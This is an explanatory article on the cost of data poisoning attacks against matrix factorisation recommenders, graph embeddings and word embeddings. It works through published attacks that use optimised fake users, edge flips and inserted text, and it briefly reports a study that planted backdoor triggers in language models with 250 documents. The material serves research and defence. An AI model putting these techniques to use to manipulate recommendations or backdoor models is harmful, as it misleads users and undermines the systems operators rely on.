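# The cost of data poisoning attacks on matrix factorisation, graph embeddings and word embeddings

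## The matrices these systems learn from, and how an attack's cost is counted

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds records to a machine-learning model's training data, or changes existing ones, to make the trained model behave as they want. Recommender systems, graph embeddings and word embeddings are vulnerable because they learn from data that outsiders help to write. Anyone can open an account on a shopping site and rate its products, follow strangers on a social network, or edit a Wikipedia article that a company will later use as training text.

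Matrix factorisation, graph embeddings and word embeddings all start from a large table of numbers in which most cells are empty, and compress it into a short list of numbers for each user, product, network member or word. Each list is a vector, and vectors that place related things close together are called embeddings. An attacker who changes a few cells can move the vectors to promote a product, misplace a network member or give a word new neighbours.

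Researchers count the cost of these attacks in percentages of users, numbers of links, numbers of word sequences or minutes of computing. These units make sense only alongside the tables they refer to.

### Three tables, mostly empty

A recommender's table has one row for each user and one column for each item, and each filled cell holds a rating. Here are three invented users and four films:

| | Alien | Amélie | Heat | Up |
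|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | | 4 | |
| Ben | | 5 | | 4 |
| Carla | 4 | | | |

Five of the twelve cells hold a rating, so the density of this matrix (the share of cells with an observation) is 42%. Real rating matrices are far sparser because any single user is likely to have rated only a small percentage of the possible items (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009, *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*). The matrix becomes even sparser as a site adds users and films, if each person still rates the same number of films. Doubling both users and films then produces four times as many cells but only twice as many ratings.

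A network, or graph, consists of nodes and the links (edges) between them. Its table, the adjacency matrix, has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Take four people in a chain, where A knows B, B knows C and C knows D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

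For text, a program slides a window along the words and counts which ones appear near each other. With a window of one word to either side, the phrase "strong tea and strong coffee" gives this co-occurrence matrix:

| | strong | tea | and | coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| strong | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tea | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| and | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Tea" and "coffee" never appear together, but both have a count in the "strong" column, which lets a word embedding place them near each other.

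Row mass is the sum of a row's entries. For a word, it tracks frequency. For a node in the adjacency matrix, it equals the node's degree, the number of links the node has. For a film, it is the number of ratings, if the rating matrix is transposed so that films are rows and each rating counts as 1.

A blank or a 0 means something different in each table. Ana's blank under *Up* is a missing value, and she may love the film or hate it. The 0 between A and D means that they are not linked in the network. The 0 between "tea" and "coffee" is correct for this text, but a longer text would probably have given a higher count.

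### Matrix factorisation

Matrix factorisation approximates a large matrix by the product of two thin ones. In the version Koren and his colleagues describe, each user u gets a vector pᵤ and each item i a vector qᵢ, typically with 20 to 100 entries. The predicted rating is their dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If Ana's vector is (2, 0.5) and *Alien*'s is (2.4, 0.4), the prediction is 4.8 + 0.2 = 5. If *Up* has the vector (0.5, 3), the prediction for Ana's blank cell is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5. A matrix of a million users and 100,000 items has a hundred billion cells, while storing a 50-entry vector for each user and item takes only 55 million numbers.

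Training looks for the vectors that minimise the squared error on the known ratings rᵤᵢ, plus a penalty:

sum over known (u, i) of (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ)² + λ (‖pᵤ‖² + ‖qᵢ‖²)

The penalty, whose strength is λ, keeps the vectors short so that the model does not fit the few known ratings too closely and predict the unknown ones badly. The sum runs over known cells only, so blank cells do not affect the fit.

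An attacker can change the predictions for Ana without changing her row. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2016) include real and fake users in the same training problem. Each user has a separate vector, but they all share one set of item vectors. A fake user who gives five stars to both *Alien* and an obscure film pulls the obscure film's vector towards *Alien*'s, which raises the film's predicted rating for Ana. The size of the increase depends partly on how many honest ratings hold the film's vector in place.

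### Walks as sentences

The adjacency matrix of the chain has no link between A and C, although they have a friend in common. *DeepWalk* (Perozzi, Al-Rfou and Skiena, 2014) recovers such indirect relations by turning the graph into text. It starts several random walks from every node, and each walk moves to a randomly chosen neighbour for a fixed number of steps. The nodes are treated as words and the walks as sentences, so a method for learning word vectors can run on them unchanged.

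On the chain, one possible walk is A, B, C, D. A window of two steps to either side yields the linked pairs A–B, B–C and C–D, and also the unlinked pairs A–C and B–D. Perozzi and his co-authors also justify borrowing a word-embedding method for graphs by pointing to a statistical similarity. Frequencies follow a power law both in short walks over the YouTube social graph and in the text of 100,000 Wikipedia articles, with a few nodes or words appearing very often and most appearing rarely. Row masses in both kinds of table therefore differ enormously, which matters to an attacker choosing a target.

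### Pointwise mutual information

Raw counts are a poor measure of association, because a word like "the" co-occurs with everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for frequency. Write C(w, c) for the number of times word w appears with context word c, R(w) and R(c) for their row masses, and T for the total of all cells. Then

PMI(w, c) = log ( C(w, c) · T / ( R(w) · R(c) ) )

If w and c co-occurred only by chance, they would do so about R(w) · R(c) / T times. PMI is the logarithm of the ratio of the actual count to this chance count, so it is positive for pairs that co-occur more often than they would by chance and negative for pairs that co-occur less often.

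In 2014 Levy and Goldberg's *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* connected this measure to word2vec, a popular program for learning word vectors. One of word2vec's methods, skip-gram with negative sampling, goes through the text one word-context pair at a time, without building a matrix. For each pair, it raises the dot product of the word and context vectors and lowers the dot product of the word vector with each of k context vectors drawn at random.

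Levy and Goldberg worked out where the upward and downward pushes on a pair's dot product balance. A pair (w, c) gets C(w, c) pushes upwards and, on average, k · R(w) · R(c) / T pushes downwards. The dot product represents the logarithm of the odds that a pair is real and not a random draw, so its best value is the logarithm of the ratio of upward to downward pushes, which is exactly PMI(w, c) − log k. The method therefore factorises a PMI matrix, shifted down by log k, without writing it out.

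The proof assumes vectors long enough for every dot product to take its best value regardless of the others, but real vectors are too short for that. On English Wikipedia with k = 1, Levy and Goldberg found that trained vectors of 100 dimensions missed the best possible value of the training objective by 31.4%, and vectors of 1,000 dimensions by 7.4%. When vectors are too short, training penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on infrequent ones. A handful of planted co-occurrences therefore has little weight in the objective, and may be partly lost in the compression.

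The PMI matrix also has a practical defect. A pair that never co-occurs has a PMI of log 0, which is minus infinity, and most pairs never co-occur. Writing 0 into those cells creates an oddity: two common words that met once get a negative entry, while two equally common words that never met get a higher one. The usual remedy is to set all negative values to zero as well. With the shift included, this gives the shifted positive PMI:

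SPPMI(w, c) = max ( PMI(w, c) − log k, 0 )

The clipped matrix is sparse, and Levy and Goldberg found that with k = 1 it misses the best value of the objective by only 0.00009%. *Humpty Dumpty* (Schuster, Schuster and colleagues, 2020), which attacks word embeddings by inserting text, includes the zero floor in its formula for the optimum of word2vec. The proof gives the unclipped matrix as the optimum, but the clipped matrix is a very good approximation to it.

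### Two co-occurrences against fifty-one

The floor at zero gives an attacker a threshold to clear, and its height depends on row mass. Suppose the co-occurrence counts of a small corpus add up to 10,000. The target word is "violin", with a row mass of 200. The attacker wants to associate it with a source word that has never appeared near it, and there is no shift (k = 1). Every added co-occurrence puts 1 into two mirror-image cells, so it raises both row masses by 1 and the total by 2. After n additions the clipped entry rises above zero once

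n · (10,000 + 2n) > (R + n) · (200 + n)

where R is the source word's original row mass.

Suppose the source is an obscure brand name with a row mass of 50. One addition is too few, because 10,002 is less than 51 · 201 = 10,251. Two are enough, because 20,008 is greater than 52 · 202 = 10,504.

Now suppose the source is "house", with a row mass of 2,000. After 50 additions, the left side is 505,000 and the right is 512,500. The fifty-first makes the left side larger, at 515,202 against 514,801. "House" needs more additions than the brand name mostly because its chance count is 40 rather than 1. The rest of the difference comes from the attack itself, because each planted co-occurrence also makes both words more frequent, which raises the count expected by chance. If the row masses and the total had stayed fixed, 41 additions would have been enough.

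A positive entry does not by itself make "house" a close neighbour of "violin", and a real corpus is millions of times larger than this one. But the example shows why an attack can need much more added text for one word than for another in the same corpus. It also shows why the attacker's search is difficult: below the threshold the clipped entry stays at exactly zero, so a small change in the counts does not affect it. *Humpty Dumpty* points out that optimisation methods that follow a slope therefore have none to follow there.

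### Poisoning as two nested problems

Training is an optimisation problem, and the attacker has another one wrapped around it. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, a survey, put it in a general form. In simplified notation:

choose P, within the budget, to maximise Attack( θ(P) )

where θ(P) is the θ that minimises Loss( D + P; θ )

D is the honest data, P is the poison, and θ is the model's parameters, which here are the vectors. The lower line describes the victim's training. The upper line describes the attacker's choice of P, which has to anticipate that training because P matters only through its effect on the resulting model. An attacker can solve the two problems together by repeatedly training a model on D and P and then adjusting P.

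The "Attack" function depends on the attacker's aim. Li and colleagues define one version that rewards any change to the predictions and another that adds up the predicted ratings of chosen items, which suits a seller promoting a film. They limit the attacker to αm fake users on a site with m real users, and each fake user to at most B ratings.

For graphs, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, allow the attacker f edge flips, each of which adds or removes a link. Their general attack maximises the loss that the victim minimises. The random walks make this difficult, because a flip changes which walks are possible and so changes the whole training text. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid sampling walks by using proofs that, under certain assumptions, DeepWalk also factorises a PMI-type matrix.

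### Four costs

Each part of the nested problem imposes a cost on the attacker. The injection cost is the budget on P, and the computation cost is the work of solving the two problems. To write the problems down, the attacker needs some knowledge of D and of the victim's training, which is the cost of knowledge and access. P must also stay in place until training starts, so the attacker risks detection. An attack can have a low cost of one kind and a high cost of another.

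Injection cost is the amount of data the attacker adds or changes. For recommenders it has two parts, which *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) calls attack size (the number of fake profiles) and profile size (the number of items each one interacts with). Attack size can be very small. *SUI-Attack*, described in the survey *Poisoning Attacks against Recommender Systems* (2024), injects a single fake user and relies on choosing that user's items well.

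Attack sizes are hard to compare across these matrices because a single change to the data affects a different number of entries in each. A fake rating fills one cell. An edge flip changes two cells of the adjacency matrix, but it can redirect every walk that passes through either node and so change many co-occurrence counts. Schuster and colleagues insert sequences of up to 11 words, so one sequence can pair the source word with ten others. They define the size of an attack as the number of sequences or the number of times the most repeated word appears, whichever is larger, so 100 sequences that each contain the source word twice count as 200.

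Computation cost is the time and memory needed to work out which data to inject. The oldest recommender attacks need almost no computation. They follow a fixed recipe, such as tying the target item to popular ones, and Wang et al. note in their survey that defenders who have worked out the recipe can spot the attack. Optimised attacks need more computation, and the amount depends on the size of the table. *Humpty Dumpty* describes earlier gradient attacks on matrix factorisation as computationally prohibitive for text, because they have to factorise the matrix again at every step. The paper's own method took 3.5 minutes on average to choose which co-occurrences to add in one standard setting. The attacker first has to do about four hours of counting and training on 12 processor cores, but only once, and can reuse the results for any number of target words.

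An attacker's knowledge and access are harder to quantify. Li's team and Bojchevski and Günnemann give their attackers complete knowledge of the data and model, reasoning that a test of vulnerability should consider the worst case. An attacker who knows less can train a surrogate model to stand in for the victim's and optimise the attack against that. If training the surrogate requires querying the victim's system, the number of queries the attacker can make is a further limit. Having only part of the data may weaken an attack surprisingly little. Schuster's team gave an attacker a random 10% of the Wikipedia articles that the victim trained on, and the attack worked almost as well as with all of them and ran about ten times faster.

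Detection is a risk, which researchers usually handle by constraining the poison. Li's team generate fake users whose ratings resemble those of normal users. They also describe an attacker who wants to leave a "light trace", promoting one item while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible. Schuster's team reshape their word sequences until they are as likely as real sentences under a language model. Such disguise probably raises the injection cost, since the ratings and words that make the poison look ordinary can't also be used to advance the attacker's main goal.

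### Shares and absolute counts

Li's budget is a share of the users, whereas the budgets for edge flips and word sequences are absolute counts. The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suppose one attack needs 300 fake users on a site with 10,000 real ones, and another needs 1,000 on a site with a million. As a share of real users, the first attack is thirty times larger (3% against 0.1%). But the second needs more than three times as many fake accounts, so it costs more than three times as much for an attacker who buys them one by one.

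Neither the number of co-occurrences nor their share of the corpus total always predicts an attack's effect. Suppose the corpus in the "violin" example grows tenfold. If the new text is of the same kind, all the row masses also grow tenfold, and the attacker needs 510 co-occurrences with "house" instead of 51, which is the same share of the total. If the new text mentions neither word, their row masses remain 2,000 and 200 while the total rises to 100,000, and 5 co-occurrences are enough, a share about a hundred times smaller. The number needed depends on how much of the new data concerns the words under attack, which a percentage of the whole corpus doesn't show.

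The largest experiment on this question used language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted documents that teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so the attack on the largest model needed a share about 22 times smaller, even though the number of documents was the same.

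The PMI arithmetic suggests that the count may stay constant because ordinary text, however much of it there is, seldom contains the trigger and so hardly competes with the planted documents. Souly and colleagues point to another possible reason, that larger models learn from fewer examples. A film with thousands of honest ratings, or a word as common as "house", already has plenty of ordinary data to compete with the planted data, so a constant count for triggers is weak evidence about how many planted ratings or documents it would take to move either of them.

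## Optimised fake users against a film recommender

Li and colleagues ran their attack on MovieLens, a public dataset of 20 million ratings that 138,000 users gave to 27,000 films. Honest data is plentiful, with about 740 ratings per film and 145 per user, but only about 0.5% of the possible user-film pairs have a rating.

The attacker can add at most αm fake users, each with at most B ratings, and every rating must be between −Λ and Λ. Li's team shifted the ratings to a scale from −2 to 2, so that the midpoint is 0.

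On MovieLens, an α of 1% means 1,380 fake accounts. With B = 25, which the paper uses in one test, those accounts contribute at most 34,500 ratings, or 0.17% of all the ratings on the site. This is much less than 1% because the average real user has rated almost six times as many films as a fake one.

The attacker spends this budget on one of three objectives:

Availability = sum over blank cells of (prediction after the attack − prediction before it)²

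Integrity = sum over real users u and chosen films j of w(j) · (predicted rating of j for u)

Hybrid = μ₁ · Availability + μ₂ · Integrity

An availability attack moves the predictions as far as possible in any direction, while an integrity attack promotes or demotes particular films, each with a weight w(j). The hybrid attack promotes the chosen films when μ₂ is positive and demotes them when it is negative. A negative μ₁ penalises changes to the other predictions, so the attack leaves a "light trace".

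### A slope for every fake rating

Li and colleagues' first algorithm, projected gradient ascent (PGA), starts from random fake ratings and calculates, for each one, how much the objective would rise if that rating rose slightly. It then moves all the ratings a small step in the direction that raises the objective, brings any value outside the permitted range back into it, and repeats.

Calculating the slopes is the hard part. A fake rating affects the objective only through the trained vectors, so each slope is the product of how the vectors change with the rating and how the objective changes with the vectors. The second factor is easy to calculate because predictions are dot products, but the first is difficult because the vectors come from a training run rather than a formula.

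Li's team get round this by using a property of the finished model. At a minimum of the training loss, the slope of the loss with respect to every vector is zero. These are the optimality conditions. For the vector qᵢ of film i, the condition is

λ qᵢ = sum over users u who rated i of (rᵤᵢ − pᵤ · qᵢ) pᵤ

The left side is the pull of the penalty, which shortens the vector. The right side is the combined pull of the prediction errors, and it includes the errors on fake users' ratings. Moving every term with qᵢ to one side gives

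qᵢ = Aᵢ⁻¹ · (sum of rᵤᵢ pᵤ), where Aᵢ = λI + sum of pᵤpᵤᵀ

Aᵢ is a small square matrix with one row for each entry of a vector, and I is the identity matrix. If the user vectors on the right stay fixed, qᵢ is a simple weighted sum of the ratings. When a fake user x raises their rating of film i by one unit, qᵢ therefore changes by

Aᵢ⁻¹ pₓ

For example, suppose that vectors have one entry, λ is 1, and everyone who rated the film has the vector 1. If three honest users rate the film 1 and one fake user rates it r, then q = (3 + r) / (1 + 4), so raising r from 0 to 2 moves q from 0.6 to 1. With 98 honest ratings of 1, q = (98 + r) / 100, and the same change in r moves q from 0.98 to 1. The matrix Aᵢ has the same effect here as row mass had for word counts, since every honest rating adds to it and weakens the fake ones.

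With longer vectors, the direction also matters. For a film with weight 1, the slope of the integrity objective is

(sum of the real users' vectors) · Aᵢ⁻¹ pₓ

A fake user therefore has more influence if their tastes match those of the site's users overall. They also have more influence in directions of taste that few of the film's honest raters share, because Aᵢ is small in those directions and its inverse is large.

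The attacker can use the slopes to work out how to change the value of a rating, but not to choose which films to rate. Choosing the best B films out of 27,000 is a combinatorial problem. PGA avoids it by giving each fake user a random selection of films at the start and then changing only the values of the ratings.

### Training again at every step

The formula for the slopes holds only for a model that has finished training on the current fake ratings. Once the attacker changes those ratings, the old vectors no longer satisfy the optimality conditions, so PGA factorises the whole matrix again, with real and fake users together, before calculating the next slopes.

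This retraining accounts for nearly all of the computation cost. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, analyse the running time of attacks that retrain a model in this way. Without the extra step that their own method adds, the time is proportional to

attack steps × (T + 1) × number of ratings × vector length

where T is the number of training passes in each retraining. The 1 stands for the single pass that calculates the slopes. Suppose that the vectors have 50 entries, that training takes 100 passes and that the attack takes 100 steps. On 20 million ratings, one pass requires about a billion multiplications, the victim's own training about 100 billion, and the attack about 10 trillion. The attacker needs roughly a hundred times as much computation as the victim, and the size of the fake budget hardly affects this, because nearly all the ratings in each retraining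 are honest ones.

Retraining at every attack step is computationally feasible for data sets of this size. Li and colleagues did it on MovieLens, and Xie and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, including some with 52,643 users and almost three million ratings. *Securing Recommender System via Cooperative Training* (2024) calls such retraining computationally infeasible, which may well be true for a commercial site with billions of ratings.

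The 2024 paper also describes a way to avoid most of the retraining. The attacker adds the attack objective to the training loss and adjusts the model and the fake profiles together until both converge. But an attacker who builds the fake users one at a time still has to retrain once for each, or 1,380 times to add fake users equal to 1% of MovieLens's users. Earlier profiles can no longer change, so the attacker also has to fit each new one around them.

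The amount of computation required also limited Li's own experiments. The team attacked nuclear-norm minimisation as well, which fills in the rating matrix without fixing the length of the vectors in advance. It penalises the sum of the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly each independent pattern of taste contributes to the matrix. The resulting problem has a single global minimum, but the usual solver recomputes singular values many times, and the attacker has to run the solver at every step.

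Li and colleagues tested this version on only 1,000 users and 1,700 films because it needed more computation. The reduced matrix has 1.7 million cells, about 1/2,200 as many as the full one, and 1% of its users is ten accounts. The attacks behaved much as they did against ordinary factorisation, but this test doesn't show whether they would at full size.

### Fake users who resemble real ones

Real users rate some films far more often than others, so a profile of 25 films chosen uniformly at random from a catalogue of 27,000 looks odd. Li's team designed a second algorithm to produce fake users who are harder to tell from real ones.

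It starts by modelling normal behaviour. For each film j, the attacker calculates the mean ξⱼ and variance σⱼ² of the real users' ratings, and treats a normal user's rating as a random draw from a bell curve with that mean and variance. The formulas average over all m users, so if blanks count as 0, a film few people have rated gets a mean and variance close to zero.

The attacker then looks for fake ratings that are plausible under these curves and also serve the objective. The probability of choosing a set of fake ratings is proportional to

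exp( − sum of (rating − ξⱼ)² / 2σⱼ² + β · objective )

Increasing the parameter β makes the attack stronger but easier to detect. When β is zero, the fake users are drawn at random from the bell curves and are not designed to help the attacker.

The attacker can't sample from this distribution directly, because evaluating the objective means training the model. Li and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which produces approximate samples through many small steps. Each step moves every fake rating towards the film's mean and along the slope of the attack objective, and adds a little random noise. SGLD uses the same slopes as PGA, so it also has to factorise the matrix again at every step. At the end, the attacker keeps only the B ratings furthest from zero for each fake user and trims any that are out of range. A film with very few ratings starts near zero and is unlikely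 to be kept, so the fake profiles should favour popular films.

Fake users can rate a film further from its mean without standing out if the film divides opinion. If the slope s of the objective stayed constant, the average fake rating under the formula would be ξⱼ + σⱼ² · β · s. With β = 0.6 and s = 2, the average would shift from the mean by 0.3 for a film with a variance of 0.25 and by 1.2 for a film with a variance of 1.

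### What the fake users achieved

The experiments compare PGA and SGLD with a uniform attack, in which fake users give random ratings to random films. For availability attacks, Li's team report the root mean square error (RMSE) between the predictions for the blank cells before and after the attack. A high RMSE shows that the attack changed the predictions a lot, but it doesn't directly measure how much worse the recommendations became, because it doesn't compare the predictions with ratings that people actually gave.

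PGA produced the highest RMSE. SGLD was slightly less effective, and both did better than the uniform attack. The RMSE was slightly lower when the attacker also wanted to lower one film's rating than when the attacker pursued availability alone.

For integrity attacks, Li and colleagues chose a random film from those with an average predicted rating of around 0.8, or 3.8 on a scale from one to five. An attacker trying only to lower the film's rating could bring its average down to about −0.3, or 2.7 on the five-point scale. When the attacker also tried to limit changes to other predictions, the average fell only to about −0.1, a drop about a fifth smaller.

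Li's team applied one test to the fake profiles, a paired t-test comparing the films that fake users rated with those that normal users rated. The test found a significant difference for PGA's profiles, with a p-value below 0.05. For SGLD's profiles with β = 0.6, the p-value was about 0.7, so the test found no evidence of a difference. Li and colleagues had used the same test to choose that value of β, so the result shows that an attacker can tune profiles to pass a known check. A detector that examines other features may still catch SGLD's profiles. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, found that a trained classifier worked well against PGA's profiles.

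An anonymous NIPS 2016 reviewer of the paper by Li and colleagues doubted that the optimisation was worth the effort. In the reviewer's reading of the graphs, PGA and SGLD did little better than the uniform attack at raising the system's error until fake profiles made up 10% or even 15%. If those percentages are shares of real users, that means 13,800 to 20,700 accounts on MovieLens. On that reading, an attacker with 1% fake profiles who only wanted to disrupt the site could have filled in the ratings at random.

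The same reviewer called the uniform attack a strawman for integrity attacks, because even an unsophisticated attacker promoting a film would make sure to rate it. The arithmetic supports the objection. If 1,380 fake users each rate 25 random films out of 27,000, an average film receives only one or two fake ratings, compared with about 740 honest ones. An attacker promoting a film would have all 1,380 accounts rate it. Beating the uniform attack at promotion is therefore easy, and the comparison can't show how much of PGA's advantage came from calculating slopes.

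Another reviewer suspected that choosing films at random would weaken PGA itself, although the results showed no sign of this. Reviewers also noted that the evidence was limited to one data set and to an attacker who knew every rating in it.

### What the slopes leave out

Li and colleagues simplify the slope calculation by holding the real users' vectors fixed, so their formulas omit any effect a fake rating has on those vectors. In a real training run, if a fake rating moves the vector of *Alien*, the vectors of everyone who rated *Alien* also move, because training refits them to those ratings. This changes the ratings predicted for those users on every other film.

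The shortcut also leaves out the most useful way to promote a film. A fake user who rates both *Alien* and an obscure film pulls the obscure film towards *Alien* through the fake user's own vector. The formulas have no term for this effect, because they let a rating of *Alien* change only the vectors of *Alien* and the fake user. If the attacker only wants to promote the obscure film, the formulas give a slope of exactly zero for every fake rating of another film. PGA would push the fake ratings of the obscure film up to the limit and leave the rest at their random starting values. Retraining at every step doesn't fix this, because it updates the vectors but doesn't add the missing term.

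Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argue that earlier attacks calculated their slopes inaccurately. Their alternative is to calculate the slopes through the training run itself. Training by gradient descent is a long series of small updates, and each update is an explicit formula:

new vectors = old vectors − step size × slope of the training loss

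The fake ratings are part of the training loss, so they affect every update. The attacker starts from the attack objective at the end of training and applies the chain rule to each update, from last to first, which programmers call unrolling the training run. Adding up the contributions gives the slope of the objective with respect to each fake rating, including indirect effects such as the pull of *Alien* on the obscure film.

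The extra accuracy mainly requires more memory. Computing one set of slopes takes time and memory of order Lm, where L is the number of training updates and m is the size of the model. The time is a minor concern because Li's method also has to train the model before each step. But working backwards requires the vectors from every update, whereas Li's formulas need only the final ones.

If each vector has 50 four-byte entries, one copy of all the vectors takes about 33 megabytes on the full MovieLens data with 1% fake users. Storing a copy for each of 1,000 training updates takes about 33 gigabytes. An attacker short of memory can go back through only the last few updates, but then the slopes again leave out part of the effect.

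Xie's team compared PGA with the unrolled attack on three data sets, including Gowalla, a record of places that people visited. They added one fake user for every 100 real ones and counted how many users had at least one of five target items in their top 20 recommendations. The table gives the results against the same type of matrix factorisation model that the attacker used to optimise the profiles.

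| Data set | Fake users | No attack | Random profiles | PGA (Li and colleagues) | Unrolled training (Tang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 60 | 6.14% | 6.20% | 6.72% | 7.43% |
| Gowalla | 131 | 1.19% | 1.17% | 1.28% | 1.35% |
| Amazon-book | 526 | 0.162% | 0.163% | 0.179% | 0.182% |

The random profiles here are a fairer baseline than Li's uniform attack, because every fake user interacts with the target items and only the other items are random. These profiles had almost no effect, so at 1%, rating the target is not enough and the choice of the other items matters a good deal.

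On MovieLens-1M, a smaller dataset with 6,014 users, the unrolled attack's 60 fake accounts got a target item recommended to about 78 more people, compared with about 35 for PGA. On Gowalla and Amazon-book, the gap between the two attacks is about as large as the spread Xie and colleagues report across their ten runs, so the unrolled attack's advantage there is uncertain.

PGA's objective, rather than its gradients, may explain some of its deficit. Fang and colleagues note that Li's attack aims to manipulate the predictions for all the missing ratings, and they consider it unsatisfactory for getting an item into people's recommendation lists. Raising a film's predicted rating from 2 stars to 3 for everybody counts as a success under Li's integrity objective, even if the film enters nobody's top 20. The unrolled attack in Xie's comparison uses an objective that rewards ranking the target above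 other items. Later researchers who wanted to promote a product with few resources designed their attacks to target the recommendation lists directly.

Both attacks also depend on knowing what model the victim uses. In another test on MovieLens-1M, Xie and colleagues optimised the unrolled attack on one type of matrix factorisation, then trained four kinds of recommender on the poisoned data. HR@10, the share of users with a target item among their top ten recommendations, rose by 32% over the clean data when the victim used the same model, but by only 16% to 22% when it used one of the other three. An attacker who guesses the model wrongly can therefore lose between a third and a half of the gain, even after doing all the computation, including retraining at every step.

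## Promoting one product with a small share of fake users

Fang and colleagues designed their attack around the recommendation lists themselves, rather than the predicted ratings that Li's team targeted. The attacker tries to maximise HR@10, the share of real users whose top ten recommendations include the target item. Every fake user gives the target the highest possible rating and rates up to 20 other items, called filler items.

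An attacker can't follow the slope of a hit rate, because it stays constant while the target moves from 5,000th place to 11th and then jumps. Fang's team replace it with a smooth loss that compares the target with each item i in each user's top ten:

sum over users u and items i in u's top ten of g( predicted rating of i − predicted rating of target )

where g(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x/b))

The function g is close to 1 when the other item is ahead and close to 0 when the target is ahead, so the sum roughly counts the places the target still has to gain. Fang's team set b to 0.01, which gives g a slope of 25 when the two items are tied but only 0.0045 when the target is a tenth of a star behind. The attack therefore focuses almost entirely on users whose lists the target is close to entering.

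The attacker builds the fake users one at a time. For each one, the algorithm calculates an ideal rating for every item and keeps the 20 items with the largest values as fillers. It then replaces the calculated ratings with ones drawn from a bell curve around each item's real average. PGA, the attack by Li's team, instead picks its fillers at random and calculates their ratings. Both attacks use the same formulas for the slopes, which hold the real users' vectors fixed, so any advantage of the newer attack must come from its objective and its choice of items.

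### Estimating influence without retraining

Fang's team sum the loss over only the 400 real users whose ratings have the most influence on the target's predicted ratings before the attack. Measuring that influence exactly would mean deleting one rating, retraining the model, recording how the target's predictions change, and repeating this for every rating. On their Yelp data, that would take 504,713 retrainings.

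Influence functions estimate the same changes from a single trained model. Deleting a rating is the same as reducing its weight in the training loss to zero, and calculus gives the direction and speed at which the trained vectors move as the weight falls. If the data has n ratings and the training loss is their average error, deleting one rating changes a prediction by approximately

(1/n) · (slope of the prediction) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the rating's error)

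Both slopes are with respect to the vectors, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The last factor is the rating's pull on the vectors. H⁻¹ converts this pull into a change in the vectors, which is larger where few other ratings constrain them. The first slope converts that change into a change in the predicted rating.

The influence formula's estimate of how much removing a rating changes an item's vector is least reliable for items with few ratings, which are often the ones a seller wants to promote. For example, if a film's vector has one entry, every rater's vector is 1 and the penalty λ is 1, then two ratings of 2 stars and one of 5 give the film a vector of 9/4, or 2.25. Removing the 5 lowers this to 4/3, a drop of 0.92, but the formula estimates a drop of (5 − 2.25)/4, or 0.69. With 98 ratings of 2 stars and one of 5, the true drop is 0.0302 and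 the estimate is 0.0299.

The Hessian is also very large. With 64 entries per vector, the Yelp model has about 2.4 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 5.5 trillion entries. The usual solution is to calculate the product of H⁻¹ and a gradient step by step, without writing out the matrix.

Fang's team score each user by adding up the absolute changes that deleting each of the user's ratings would cause in the target's predictions. They define a group's influence as the sum of its members' scores, so the most influential group of 400 is the 400 highest scorers. This definition ignores overlap, because two users with the same tastes both count in full even if removing only one of them would hardly change the model.

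Users who influence the predictions for the target item don't necessarily have recommendation lists it can easily enter, so experiments are needed to justify concentrating on them. The table gives HR@10 on the Yelp data, which has 11,534 users and 25,229 items. The last three columns show versions of the new attack that sum the loss over different sets of users.

| Fake users | Accounts | No attack | PGA | 400 random users | All users | 400 influential users |
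|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 35 | 0.15% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 0.5% | 58 | 0.15% | 16.2% | 16.5% | 23.0% | 22.6% |
| 1% | 115 | 0.15% | 41.6% | 41.7% | 43.2% | 44.2% |
| 5% | 577 | 0.15% | 64.4% | 65.3% | 68.1% | 68.1% |

An attack using the 400 influential users works about as well as one using all 11,534, though slightly worse when 0.5% of users are fake. On the second data set, 88,639 ratings of digital music on Amazon, it does better than the full set by up to two percentage points. Selecting influential users probably helps mainly by reducing computation, because the attacker gets about the same result from 3.5% of the users. The reduction is limited because the attacker still has to refit the model for each new fake user.

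The new attack has its largest relative advantage when there are few accounts. With 35 accounts it achieves almost three times PGA's hit rate, but with 577 it is less than four percentage points ahead.

### Why fifty-eight accounts were enough

With 0.5% fake users, the attacker adds 58 accounts and about 1,200 ratings, or 0.24% of the ratings in the Yelp data. The number of people with the target product in their top ten lists rises from about 17 to about 2,600, or roughly 45 more people per fake account.

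This is less surprising given that an average item in the data has only 20 ratings. Adding 58 fake ones means that half a per cent of the site's users supply about three quarters of the item's ratings.

The type of recommender probably also matters. The model in Fang's tests trains only on known ratings, so the thousands of people who never rated the target don't lower its score. In Xie's experiments, PGA with the same 1% share of fake users raised the hit rate on MovieLens-1M only from 6.14% to 6.72%. The model there was weighted matrix factorisation (WRMF), which learns from clicks or purchases. It counts every click as 1 and every blank as 0, with less weight on the blanks, so each person who hasn't clicked on the target lowers its score slightly. The data sets and list lengths also differed, but the gap between Fang's and Xie's results is far larger than any between two attacks in the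 same experiment.

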